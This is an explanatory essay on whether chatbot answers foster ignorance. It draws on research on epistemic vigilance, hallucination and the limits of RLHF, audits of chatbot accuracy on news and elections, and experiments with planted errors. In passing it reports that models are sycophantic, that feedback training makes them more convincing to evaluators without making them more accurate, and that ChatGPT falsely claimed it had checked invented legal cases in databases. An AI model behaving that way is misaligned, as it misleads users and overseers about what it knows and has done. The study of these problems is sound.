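# How chatbot answers shape what people believe, and whether generative AI fosters ignorance

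## What does it mean to say that chatbots foster ignorance?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and converses in ordinary language. Most current ones, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have begun asking chatbots about symptoms, homework, the news and other things they used to look up or ask another person about. Critics say this makes people worse at knowing things, because fluent, confident answers discourage checking and agreeable ones can lead some users to false certainty or even delusion. Defenders reply that chatbots also explain hard subjects to people who would never have read about them otherwise. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, but their results conflict, often because their studies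 compare chatbots with different things.

### Spennemann's argument

The boldest published version of the claim that chatbots foster ignorance comes from Dirk Spennemann, a researcher at Charles Sturt University in Australia. He raised it in a September 2023 preprint, *Will the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence Become an Age of Public Ignorance?*, and made the same argument in a peer-reviewed essay, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Public Knowledge* (2025).

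His argument starts with access to sources. Before printing, the clergy and the guilds held most specialist knowledge and guarded it. The press let knowledge travel without the person who held it, although publishers then decided what was worth printing. The web let almost anyone publish and read. Search engines then became gatekeepers, since most people never look past the first page of results. But that page still gave users a choice of sources, and each source included material they had not asked for and might learn from.

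A chatbot gives the user one answer instead of several to choose from. The answer is tailored to the question and written in an authoritative tone, and asking again produces broadly the same one. Spennemann particularly emphasizes Google's decision to place an AI summary above its links, which turned a company that ranked other people's pages into a supplier of knowledge. The summary's wording also changes from one request to the next, so outsiders cannot check what a given user saw. Chatbots link to their sources, but Spennemann expects very few people to follow the links.

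The rest of his argument is a forecast that people who get used to chatbots at work will also use them at home. Most will take whichever answer requires the least effort and use slower methods less. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. He says that critical thinking was already in steep decline, and that the public has come to accept sources it once looked down on, such as Wikipedia. Once enough people receive similar answers, he predicts, those answers will become accepted as common knowledge. He proposes compulsory teaching of information literacy at every level of education.

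Spennemann calls his own proposition "polemic". He collected no data and used strategic foresight, a method that extends present trends into possible futures. Some of those trends are less well supported than others. His evidence for the decline of critical thinking is mostly that people trust influencers and dismiss experts, which is not a direct measure of how well they reason. He notes that Wikipedia's quality is mixed but does not show that relying on it left the public knowing less.

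The observation about comparing sources is better supported, because others describe the same shift. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) reports that users are moving away from finding, reading and sifting material themselves. But it also describes an AI assistant whose simplified summaries of judicial opinions helped non-experts understand the key features of a ruling. Few of those readers would have worked through the opinions unaided, so it is hard to say that they lost a habit of comparing sources.

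Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it themselves. On their account, the condition persists even when the answers are accurate. Better chatbots would make it worse, since people would have less reason to check.

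### Four kinds of ignorance

Whether someone can become more ignorant by accepting a correct answer depends on what ignorance is, and philosophers disagree about that. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Rik Peels's book *Ignorance* (2023) sets out the main positions. On the standard view, ignorance is the absence of knowledge, so someone who holds a true belief for no good reason is still ignorant of that fact. Peels defends a narrower view, that ignorance is the absence of true belief. Duncan Pritchard holds that an ignorant person ought to have inquired properly and did not.

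For Peels, then, a user who accepts a correct answer uncritically is not ignorant of the fact it states, whatever the effect on her judgment. On the standard view, whether she is ignorant depends on whether trusting a mostly reliable machine is a good enough basis for knowledge. People rely on encyclopedias and doctors in much the same way, and few would call them ignorant for it. So Epistemia describes a real change in how people form their beliefs, but calling that change ignorance requires a further argument about which sources deserve trust.

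Experiments cannot settle the definition of "fostering ignorance", but they can measure narrower things, four of which matter here. A person who asks a chatbot why there are seasons can serve as an example.

- She may come away with a false belief, for instance that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. A quiz straight afterwards would pick this up.
- She may have missing knowledge. The chatbot told her the right answer, she used it, and a week later she cannot recall it. To detect this, researchers have to test her later and without the chatbot.
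- She may lack understanding. She can repeat that the Earth's axis is tilted but cannot work out what season it is in Australia in July. This takes a question that the chatbot's answer did not cover.
- Her confidence may outrun her accuracy. Over many such questions she says she is 95% sure and is right 70% of the time. Researchers call the match between the two figures calibration.

A chatbot can correct a user's false belief without improving their understanding, and the user may come away overestimating their own expertise. A study that finds higher quiz scores therefore does not refute criticism about understanding or overconfidence.

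"Detachment from reality", the more serious charge, can mean several things. The mildest form is unwarranted certainty, where a person is surer than the evidence allows but would back down if shown it. In more serious cases, she stops accepting correction from friends or experts and goes back to the chatbot for reassurance. The most extreme form is clinical delusion, a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence and that other people in her community do not share. Evidence about one end of this range is little help in understanding the other. An experiment that raises average confidence by a few points does not show that chatbots cause psychosis, nor can we judge how ordinary users are faring from a psychiatric case report.

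### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Both charges rest partly on how chatbots work. In pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, developers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its internal settings until it predicts well what comes next. To produce an answer, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) described this as generating statistically likely continuations of word sequences. After "The chemical symbol for gold is", the likely continuation is "Au", because so much text gives "Au" as the symbol for gold. No step in this basic process checks whether the finished sentence is true.

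A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, and much of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare the model's answers, and the training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model far more useful, but it rewards answers that look good to raters, even when they are not correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Raters also tend to like agreement, which is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or validate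 its users beyond what the facts support.

However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which RLHF reduced false output, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A plausible explanation for why RLHF can both harm and improve accuracy is that raters recognise familiar myths but cannot spot an invented date. Developers have since added web search, written-out reasoning steps and training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models had become better at recalling facts, but that even leading ones still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates.

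A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. For example, in May 2025 Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong.

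Their explanation has two parts. Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn a person's birthday only from text that mentions it, because nothing else about the person predicts it. They prove a lower bound on errors by considering how well the model would sort statements into valid and erroneous ones. Leaving aside correction terms that are usually small, the rate at which a pretrained model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it would missort those statements. This gives a rule of thumb for patternless facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

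The other part of the explanation is that developers afterwards tune their models to do well on standard tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always gives a better expected score than admitting ignorance. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. It proposes that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

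This also explains why hallucinations read like true statements. The same process produces both, and it has learned the style of a correct answer much more thoroughly than rare facts, so a made-up dissertation title has the form of a real one. Krueger and Osler (2025) add in *AI Gossip* that the invented material often appears next to things the reader knows to be true, which makes it easy to accept all of it without question. Epistemic vigilance, the mental checks by which people decide whether a source deserves belief, ordinarily relies on cues that help little when true and false answers sound alike.

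This may not be permanent, because models have at least some information about their own uncertainty, and whether it reaches the user depends on how developers train them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions and can to some extent evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that LLMs lack any ability to monitor their own uncertainty, so that hallucination follows from the architecture, therefore looks too strong. Kalai and colleagues also note that a system could avoid hallucination altogether by answering a fixed set of questions and otherwise saying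 "I don't know", but few people would want to use such a system.

### Compared with what?

If developers can change how a chatbot behaves, the effect of chatbots depends on what the developers choose. It also depends on the comparison condition, meaning whatever a study measures the chatbot group against. In a hypothetical quiz about a new medicine, a woman would score 60 out of 100 with no help, 75 with a search engine, and 70 with a chatbot. A researcher who compares the chatbot with no help would correctly report a gain of 10 points, and one who compares it with search would correctly report a loss of 5.

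The useful comparison depends on what people would do without a chatbot. Suppose 40% of a population of people just like her would have searched and the rest would not. Their average without chatbots would be 66, so the chatbot's 70 is an improvement. If more than two-thirds would have searched, the chatbot would lower the average. The same chatbot could therefore raise knowledge among people who rarely look anything up and lower it among habitual researchers. Spennemann's argument concerns people who give up comparing sources, so a study that compares a chatbot with no help at all cannot test it, however large the sample.

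Researchers can also compare a chatbot with a human expert, or with the same chatbot under different instructions. If our quiz-taker scored 80 with a version that made her attempt each question first, her 70 with the ordinary version would look like the result of poor design. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) finds this pattern in research on learning, where generative AI can help students if designers give them suitable support and can hurt them if designers don't.

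A tool can help each of its users today and still leave everyone knowing less later. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how this might happen. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People acquire the two together. For example, a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She makes all the effort, but most of the benefit of that addition goes to others. If an AI system gives her good advice about the patient, she sensibly puts in less effort. Her decisions improve, but she adds less to medical knowledge. If enough people do the same, the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, and in the extreme case it vanishes.

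In this model, people lose knowledge even though nobody is gullible, the AI's advice is good, and nobody has to acquire a false belief. Past a certain point, more accurate advice makes society worse off in the long run, and deliberately making the advice less precise could help. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. The result is theoretical, and knowledge collapses only if people cut their own effort sharply once the AI has met their immediate needs. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) says that summaries of the model frequently omit this condition.

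## Why might fluent answers lower people's guard?

Many critics of chatbots worry more about gullibility than about a slow loss of shared knowledge. They think people believe a chatbot's answer because it is well written. Whether they are right depends on how people ordinarily decide whom to believe, and on whether those methods still work with a machine.

### How people decide what to believe

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that listeners want true information, while speakers want to have some effect on them, which a falsehood sometimes achieves better than the truth. Listeners who believed everything could easily lose more from communication than they gained, yet people talk constantly and mostly benefit from it. Sperber and colleagues infer that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for filtering what others tell them, called epistemic vigilance,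 which evolved alongside the ability to communicate.

People filter information partly by judging its source. A reliable informant must be competent (she has the information) and benevolent (she intends to share it). People judge both partly from her record. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who were right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. But adults also use crude shortcuts. In one experiment, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People are also bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training.

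Listeners also check the content of what they are told. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. As you take in her sentence, you remember that doctors train for many years, so you notice the clash with little extra effort. You then have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job. This check works whoever is speaking, but only if the listener already has relevant beliefs.

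Some psychologists hold instead that people accept whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. People distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to participants what a Monishna was, so they had no reason to make an effort. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people hardly think about collisions but always watch a little, and watch more closely when someone behaves oddly.

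On this account, a chatbot user's vigilance is already low, and how she responds to a wrong answer depends on whether anything in it makes her more vigilant. A person who asks an idle trivia question is in much the same position as Gilbert's participants, so we should not expect her to check the answer carefully, whatever its source.

### Does fluency make a statement seem true?

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in a statement. Psychologists mostly study it through repetition. Participants rate how interesting a set of statements is, and later judge a mix of old and new statements as true or false. They call the old ones true more often. The usual explanation for this "illusory truth effect" is that repeated statements are easier to process and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.

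Researchers long assumed that repetition made claims more believable only when people did not know the answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with claims that participants could have rejected from their own knowledge, such as "The Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth." Repetition made known falsehoods more believable too. In the better of the two statistical models the researchers compared, people consulted their knowledge only when they had not already judged the claim by its fluency.

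That second finding now looks doubtful. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed seven earlier data sets with improved models and found that the data could not show whether fluency or knowledge comes first. In a new experiment, 198 people each judged 120 statements, including some absurd ones. Repetition still made the absurd falsehoods slightly more believable, but the effect was less than half as large as for true statements (standardised effects of 0.17 and 0.37). The model in which knowledge comes first fitted these results much better. In another experiment, with 126 students, helpful hints made people far better at telling true statements from false ones but did not shrink the repetition effect. So knowledge protects people a good deal, though not completely.

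Prompting people to think about accuracy can also help. According to the British Psychological Society, rating a statement's truth when they first see it keeps people from finding it more believable when it is repeated, but only if they know enough to rate it. For example, it did not help with the false claim that the twenty-first US president was Garfield.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. The experiments varied repetition, whereas a chatbot's answer is easy to take in because it is well organised, and the user usually reads it once. People may also mark a statement "true" in a quiz without believing it enough to act on it. Most of what people read elsewhere is fluent too. An encyclopedia article is just as polished, so polish alone can hardly explain why someone would trust a chatbot more, though it might explain why they trust it more than a friend who hesitates.

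### Maynard's hypothesis

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Andrew Maynard (2026), a researcher at Arizona State University, combines these ideas into the hypothesis that chatbots can get past people's vigilance without deceiving anyone. He argues that chatbots really have the qualities that make people trust a human adviser, but that those qualities mean something different in a chatbot than in a person.

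Explaining a difficult subject smoothly is hard for someone who hasn't thought about it, so a smooth explanation is evidence of understanding. Suppose that 90% of people who understand tax law can explain it fluently, and 30% of people who don't understand it can bluff their way through. A fluent explanation then triples the odds that the speaker understands tax law. An LLM writes fluently close to 100% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong, so its fluency should barely change the odds that the answer is right. A reader who triples those odds anyway, out of habit, will be overconfident.

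Maynard extends this to warmth and an apparent lack of self-interest. Paying close attention to someone else's problem suggests goodwill because it takes a person time and effort, but a chatbot can do it with almost no effort. A human adviser with nothing to gain has less reason to mislead. A chatbot seems to have nothing to gain because it has no interests at all, but the company that runs it may have plenty. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals". The chatbot isn't faking them, but they don't carry the information they would in a person.

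Maynard argues that people may not discount chatbot answers as they discount advertising, because everyone can see how little effort an advertiser's claims take and what the advertiser wants. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, looks as if it took work, has no visible motive and addresses the user's own question.

He proposes four mechanisms. Users may mistake polish for understanding. They may respond to a chatbot's warm, expert manner as they would to a warm human expert, even though they know it is a machine. They may rely on the chatbot to evaluate information as well as find it, for example by asking whether an argument is good or a source is trustworthy. Finally, training on human ratings produces sycophancy, which may be harder to notice than ordinary flattery because there is no scheming person who might reveal his motives.

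Maynard expects these effects to be weaker when users have been warned that the system may mislead them, know they are making an important decision, or have repeatedly caught it making mistakes. The effects should also be weaker when users know the subject well or are comparing the answer with other sources. They should be stronger when people ask casual questions about unfamiliar subjects and the chatbot is their only source. People often use chatbots this way. But they would probably not be very vigilant towards a human source in those conditions either, so experiments need a human comparison to show whether the effects are peculiar to chatbots.

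Maynard suggests that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others. They use chatbots more, and they may check less because they trust themselves to notice errors. They may also look for the wrong errors. A programmer who reliably catches invented function names could still miss how the chatbot has framed the problem. Some users work with chatbots so closely that the output begins to feel like their own thinking. Clever people are also good at finding justifications. Maynard cites work by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which more numerate people were more politically polarised, because they used their skill selectively to defend the conclusions they preferred. He labels all of this speculation and notes that heavy use might equally teach people when to be careful. The suggestion is also in slight tension with his view that expertise protects people, though the two are compatible if knowing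 a subject helps within that subject while general cleverness elsewhere mostly adds confidence.

Maynard says that nobody has yet tested the hypothesis directly. He draws on evidence about related topics, such as repeated statements, the training of sycophantic models and short-term changes in attitude.

The theory Maynard builds on also gives two reasons to doubt his hypothesis. First, Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in communication is other people's motives, more than their incompetence. If a chatbot has no wish to mislead, users are partly right to be less suspicious of its motives, at least where its developer has nothing to gain from the answer. Second, most of Maynard's mechanisms concern the chatbot's manner, and a claim that contradicts what the user already knows should still strike her as wrong, however nicely it is put. His hypothesis is therefore most plausible for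 subjects people know little about.

### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote "Epistemic Vigilance", thinks people's defences work well. In 2020 he gathered evidence that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail. According to Maynard's summary, most propaganda, advertising and religious missions achieved little, because people are sceptical of new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with Mercier by saying he thinks misinformation is barely a problem today. But he told the interviewer that in dozens if not hundreds of experiments, good arguments and trusted authorities shifted people's views in the direction one would hope, though often not as far.

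This is a good reply to the fear that chatbots could convince the public of any falsehood, but it is less reassuring about everyday questions. Propaganda reaches people who did not ask for it and often already disagree. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a lease has requested the answer, may have no prior opinion, and is returning to a source that has usually given them good answers. On Mercier's own account, people accept what they hear in these conditions. They are usually right to, but they will also accept occasional errors. Experiments have found that chatbots can shift attitudes even on political questions, where people do hold opinions.

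Vigilance can also change, because people learn much of their scepticism. They learn to be suspicious of salespeople, and Maynard himself points out that the public learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century. People could learn to discount chatbot answers too, perhaps quickly, whereas a mismatch between human defences and chatbots would last for a very long time if evolution had fixed those defences completely.

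That kind of learning requires feedback. A person who follows a chatbot's bad recipe finds out when they taste the food, but a person who reads the wrong date for a painting may never find out, and their trust grows a little with each error they miss. We should therefore expect people to become wary much sooner in areas where mistakes are easy to notice, such as cooking or computer code, than in history or general science. Improving accuracy makes this learning harder in one respect, because people have fewer chances to learn what errors look like.

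### Can a chatbot's answer give someone knowledge?

Philosophers have mostly asked whether users have good reason to believe chatbots. This is a different question from whether chatbots mislead them, because an answer can be true or false whether or not the user has good reason to believe it.

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) goes through five ways of deciding whether to believe something online and argues that each works badly for chatbot answers.

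- **Is the source an authority?** Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people talk and no separate model of the world.
- **Does it sound like an expert?** A chatbot does, whether or not it is right.
- **Is the claim plausible?** This test can weed out absurd answers. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", and it once explained that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But a merely plausible claim deserves belief only if the speaker is asserting it rather than guessing, and a chatbot does not reliably mark the difference.
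- **Does it get right the things I already know?** With a human source, it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. ChatGPT could describe a neighbouring topic well and then get the thesis itself wrong.
- **Do several sources agree?** Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. Anyone who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot.

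Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and his last argument is too strong. Asking again would expose an invention like the birthday in Kalai and colleagues' test, which changed every time, but not an error that the model makes consistently. Chatbots that search the web also supply links, and a user who opens them can apply all the ordinary tests to the page. Magnus concludes that people lack a good account of when to trust chatbots, which is a gap in their justification. He does not claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy, and his conclusion does not establish how many people end up with false beliefs.

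In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues think users carry a habit over from human conversation to chatbots. Clear and confident speech gives a listener some reason to believe a person's testimony, the philosophers' term for what we learn by taking someone's word. Chatbot answers read like testimony, but the system calculates them statistically. Conversation with the chatbots of 2023 also flowed so easily that users could stop noticing the tool. Their reliability was hard to judge, too. A layperson who cannot follow climate science can still look at an expert's track record, her interests and whether other experts agree with her. These methods were hard to apply to chatbots because the developers kept the training data secret and even specialists could not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

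In March 2023, a member of Heersmink's team asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815, almost three centuries after his death. Google's first ten results all had the right date. By July the chatbot was answering 1502. Heersmink and colleagues also say that chatbots' answers are generally accurate. They tested the chatbot but not its users, so their claim that smooth conversation produces unwarranted trust is, like Maynard's, a reasonable guess about psychology. They suggest that chatbots show their sources and indicate how confident they are, though this would make conversation somewhat less smooth.

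A harsher charge is that everything a chatbot produces is "bullshit". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Magnus, like several earlier writers, applies the term to chatbots. His most vivid example is two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them had asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, although it had no access to any.

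ChatGPT misled that lawyer, but a correct answer would also have been bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because the term describes how a sentence came about and not how often such sentences are false. In the title of a 2022 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the writers Magnus cites, called ChatGPT a bullshit generator that could still be "amazingly useful". The charge fits a model less well when developers train it on problems with checkable answers, because they reward it for being right, which is at least a partial substitute for caring about the truth.

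Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their idea of Epistemia on seven "fault lines" between human and machine judgment. They argue that humans have sensory contact with the world, an understanding of situations, lived experience, motives, causal reasoning, awareness of their own uncertainty, and values, while a model has only statistical counterparts to these. For instance, someone who hears "say that again and see what happens" can tell from the voice that it is a threat, but a model that receives only a transcript may treat it as neutral. They also argue that connecting a model to search tools makes it more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

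These claims are about how a judgment is produced, and they do not show that readers end up with a false belief. The complaint is also much older than computers. Sperber and colleagues quote John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that other people's opinions floating in our heads make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when the opinions are true.

Reliabilists disagree with Locke. They hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no understanding or intentions. Magnus himself is happy to believe a shop's website that lists a product as out of stock. If that is reasonable, a chatbot's lack of beliefs or sincerity cannot be enough to disqualify it as a source. Reliabilists can also answer the point about search tools by saying that a chatbot becomes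 a better source if looking things up makes its answers correct more often, whatever happens inside it.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that LLMs can pass on information reliably, but argues that real knowledge requires a person to grasp the reasons for a claim or at least keep evaluating its source. Hila worries that dependable answers remove the incentive to understand, leaving people less able to do their jobs and fulfill their duties as citizens. A reliabilist can share that worry about understanding and still hold that the user knows the fact she was told.

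The harder problem for reliabilists is that a chatbot is not equally reliable about everything. A thermometer only measures temperature, whereas a chatbot's accuracy, as Magnus stresses, varies with the model, the topic and even the wording of the question. Suppose a woman asks 100 questions. Ninety are on well-covered subjects, where the chatbot is right 98% of the time, and ten are on obscure ones, where it is right half the time. If she believes every answer, she will be right about 93 times, which is better than most people manage unaided. But about five of her seven errors will come from the ten obscure questions, and she can't tell from the style of the answers which those are. If she could, she could remove most of her mistakes by checking just those ten. So reliabilism can justify most of what she believes, but she would still gain a lot from knowing where to be vigilant.

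### What experiments could show

No experiment will tell us whether Locke or the reliabilists are right about knowledge. Maynard's hypothesis, however, leads to several predictions that could fail.

If a chatbot's manner lowers people's guard, they should believe its false answers more readily than equally fluent false answers from a human. Less polished answers, such as ones that express doubt, should reduce this effect. Hedging only the answers that are likely to be wrong should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas hedging every answer would only lower trust in all of them. Maynard also suggests testing whether people notice flattery less often from a chatbot than from a person.

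Testing the speculation about sophisticated users would require measuring both how likely they are to accept a wrong answer and how many questions they ask. Someone who is half as likely as another user to accept a wrong answer, but asks ten times as many questions, still ends up with five times as many false beliefs.

The most useful thing to test is probably whether people can learn the right kind of caution, because Maynard and Mercier could both accept that people absorb errors on subjects they know nothing about. An experiment could show people which of a chatbot's answers were wrong and then test them on new ones. Average trust would be a poor measure of success, because people who afterwards reject 20% more of both the wrong and the right answers have become more suspicious but no better at telling which to believe.

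## Do people notice when a chatbot is wrong?

People can learn when to be cautious only if they notice some of a chatbot's errors. Audits published in 2026 found chatbot error rates from about 5% to 57%, depending largely on what the auditors asked and what they counted as an error. When researchers planted errors in chatbot answers, users missed them most of the time.

### How often are the answers wrong?

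The usual baseline for how often chatbots are wrong is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 45% of the answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had at least one significant issue, such as poor sourcing, missing context or a false statement. Major factual errors appeared in 20% of the answers.

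More recent chatbots do well on narrow questions. In February 2026, Stanford researchers asked six of them 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories, in six languages. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the best one, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. The six averaged about 88% overall, but only 79% in Hindi. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found no relevant article or answered from a different article on a similar subject. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%, which wouldn't strike most readers as odd.

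Ordinary users should expect accuracy below 95%. When the chatbots had to write answers instead of choosing them, accuracy fell by 16–17%. Four leading models scored 88–96% on normal questions but only 19–70% on questions that deliberately included a small falsehood. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. So someone who already has a fact wrong is more likely to get a wrong answer and is badly placed to notice it.

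Chatbots did better with false stories that governments had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In July 2026 they gave six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

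This is one of the few audits that compared chatbots with a search engine. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results, even though NPR gave a page a pass if it had a single relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them, though Google's summaries did better than Bing's. The comparison is rough because it used only 30 questions, but it suggests that Spennemann had better reason to worry about the summaries than about chatbots that search the web.

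On other subjects the reported rates are higher. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in its August 2025 audit, up from 18% a year earlier. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that the rate for ten pro-China claims in July 2026 was 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin. The claims differed, so these figures don't show whether chatbots have improved. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed on 57% of finance questions.

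The error rate an audit finds depends heavily on how it counts errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is a strict standard for a long answer. If an answer makes 20 statements and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, there is still a 33% chance that at least one is wrong.

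The other audit, in October 2026, covered practical questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report, says that 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated. Only 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers and one in ten of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

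Some errors are omissions, which are especially hard to notice because every sentence in the answer can be true. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its report, describes many of the answers as accurate, but several chatbots gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland could read a correct account of the English rules without learning that Scotland's are different.

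An audit also doesn't measure how well people do with a chatbot's help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a medical experiment in which members of the public used leading models to identify a patient's condition and decide what to do about it. They chose correctly less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. The models' own mistakes can't fully explain that result, because much of the accuracy was lost in the exchange between user and chatbot.

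### What happens when researchers plant errors

In three experiments with 1,372 people, described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled when an AI made errors so they could see whether people noticed. They were testing for "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider cognitive offloading milder, because the person keeps thinking about the result.

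Participants attempted seven problems from a test in which every problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. It included a short explanation with each answer.

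People with access to a chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with access got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Confidence averaged 65% without the chatbot and 77% with it, and did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

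The 80% figure overstates the damage, because many who followed the chatbot into an error would have made it anyway. Most people working alone also got the problems wrong, probably mostly by giving the same tempting answer. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. If right and wrong advice were equally common, people with the chatbot would score about 51% overall, 5 points better than people without it. But their confidence rose by 12 points, more than their accuracy, so they also became more overconfident.

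Shaw and Nave also found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow wrong advice and, if anything, used the chatbot less. This counts against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users are more at risk, at least for puzzles that intelligence helps people solve. The odds of following a wrong answer were about three and a half times as high for someone one standard deviation above average in trust in AI as for someone with average trust.

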